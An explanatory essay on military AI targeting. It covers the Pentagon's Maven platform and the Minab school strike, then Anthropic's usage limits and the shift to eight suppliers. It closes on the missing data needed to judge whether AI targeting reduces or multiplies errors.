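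Stanley has praised Maven for replacing "eight or nine systems" with a single display. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the AI chief's count as "six, eight, ten". Working across separate systems was slow, and a tired officer could get a digit wrong when copying coordinates from one to another. But separate systems can also show conflicting information. If the image archive shows a playground where the target database shows a barracks, someone may stop and ask why, whereas software that has merged the two may show only the barracks.

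Merging the old systems removes more protection if they had separate data. Eight displays that drew on the outdated Minab record would all have shown the same naval base, just as the four American command posts all showed the same false attack in 1979. Merging displays therefore removes less protection than merging the evidence behind them.

A single platform could be safer than the systems it replaces if its designers attached to each label its source and the date someone last confirmed it. The map could show a building last checked in 2013 in yellow, and the software could leave it out of the ranking until an analyst had looked at a recent image. Public descriptions of Maven focus on speed and contain little about such features.

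### The case for AI targeting

The military's case for AI targeting starts with the amount of data it has to process. Cooper said in March that AI tools sift through this data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that fast targeting also gave Iranian forces less chance to regroup between strikes. This can save lives on the American side, since launchers that are hit sooner have less time to fire. Recent location data is also usually more accurate, since a launcher may move from beside a warehouse to beside a clinic within a day.

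The Minab strike is the best-known argument against AI on civilian protection, but also the best argument for it. Albergotti points out that a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. Software could do both for every site on a target list. If it flagged 5 percent of 13,000 targets because their appearance or public description had changed, analysts would have a manageable 650 to examine. A false alarm would take up some of an analyst's time, and a missed change would leave civilians at the same risk as before, as long as nobody treated the absence of a flag as clearance to strike.

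That argument is about what AI could do, but Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those errors faster. Feldstein said the current systems are built to produce as many high-value targets as possible, a purpose that doesn't itself call for caution near civilian sites such as playgrounds.

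Albergotti compares the debate to the one over driverless cars, which have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but attract more outrage for each one. The comparison would be more persuasive if the Pentagon had the same kind of evidence. A car company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but no military has published equivalent data for targeting.

### Anthropic's limits and seven more suppliers

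Anthropic tried to enforce limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to Klare, it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government barred it from supplying the armed forces. The Pentagon replaced it with OpenAI and other companies. Kane and Chaudhry note that the number of suppliers approved for the most classified networks rose from one to eight after this dispute.

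A supplier's limits exclude certain uses, however good the model is. One weakness is that a private company answers to its owners, not to voters, and can change its terms with its next contract. If Klare describes the limits correctly, they also would not have applied at Minab, because a target list that an American officer approves for use in Iran involves neither an autonomous weapon nor domestic surveillance. The dispute concerned the extreme uses and did not cover the kind that led to the deaths, in the middle of the ladder, where software recommends targets and a person approves them.

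Having eight suppliers helps a headquarters catch errors only if it runs at least two of their models on the same task, compares the results and sends disagreements to a person. Even then, models from different companies share many of their errors. In the Minab case, all eight models could have processed the same outdated record correctly and still identified the school as a naval base.

A second model would be a better check if it worked from different evidence. The first model could rank sites from the target database, while the second, with no access to that database, described each site from recent images and public sources. If the first labeled a site a naval base and the second described a building with a playground, it would be worth having an officer review the disagreement.

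The additional suppliers give the Pentagon other models to use if one supplier withdraws its model or a serious fault appears. But more models also require more testing. A command with 12 tools and one model has 12 combinations to test, and with eight models it could have 96.

### What the wars cannot show

The public doesn't have the numbers needed to calculate an error rate for the 13,000 American strikes in Iran. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed there between February 28 and April 7. Dividing that by 13,000 gives about 18 deaths per 100 strikes, but the death toll also includes people killed in Israeli attacks. In addition, some of the dead were probably near military targets that the software had identified correctly.

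Cooper gave Congress a much more favourable figure. He and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 incidents from a newspaper article and concluded that only one, Minab, matched an American strike. This is not an error rate either, because it covers only incidents that reporters had heard about. Reporters tend to hear about strikes on schools, but a missile strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed in a database as a weapons store may never be counted.

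To calculate Maven's error rate, an investigator would need to know how many targets Maven recommended, how many recommendations people rejected, how many targets the military struck, and what it found when it checked a random sample afterwards. The 10 percent error rate for Lavender is based on a sample, but the officers who judged the names used their own army's changing definition of a militant.

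The other missing number is how often people would have made this kind of mistake without the software. In 1999, before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after CIA officers picked out the wrong building and military databases still had the embassy at its old address. Planners without AI might well have hit the Minab school too.

Without AI, people would probably have struck fewer targets, which complicates any comparison of error rates. Suppose people alone would have made 3,000 strikes and been wrong in 2 percent of them, and that AI halved the error rate but allowed 13,000 strikes. The wrong strikes would rise from 60 to 130, so an official could truthfully call the system twice as accurate even though it had more than doubled the number of mistakes.

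Lewis advises assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse. A command could do part of this before a strike by taking a random sample of Maven's recommendations and giving the raw intelligence to a second team that cannot see the ranking or the target database. If the second team rejected 3 of every 100 targets the first had approved, the command would have its first estimate of what its reviewers were missing.
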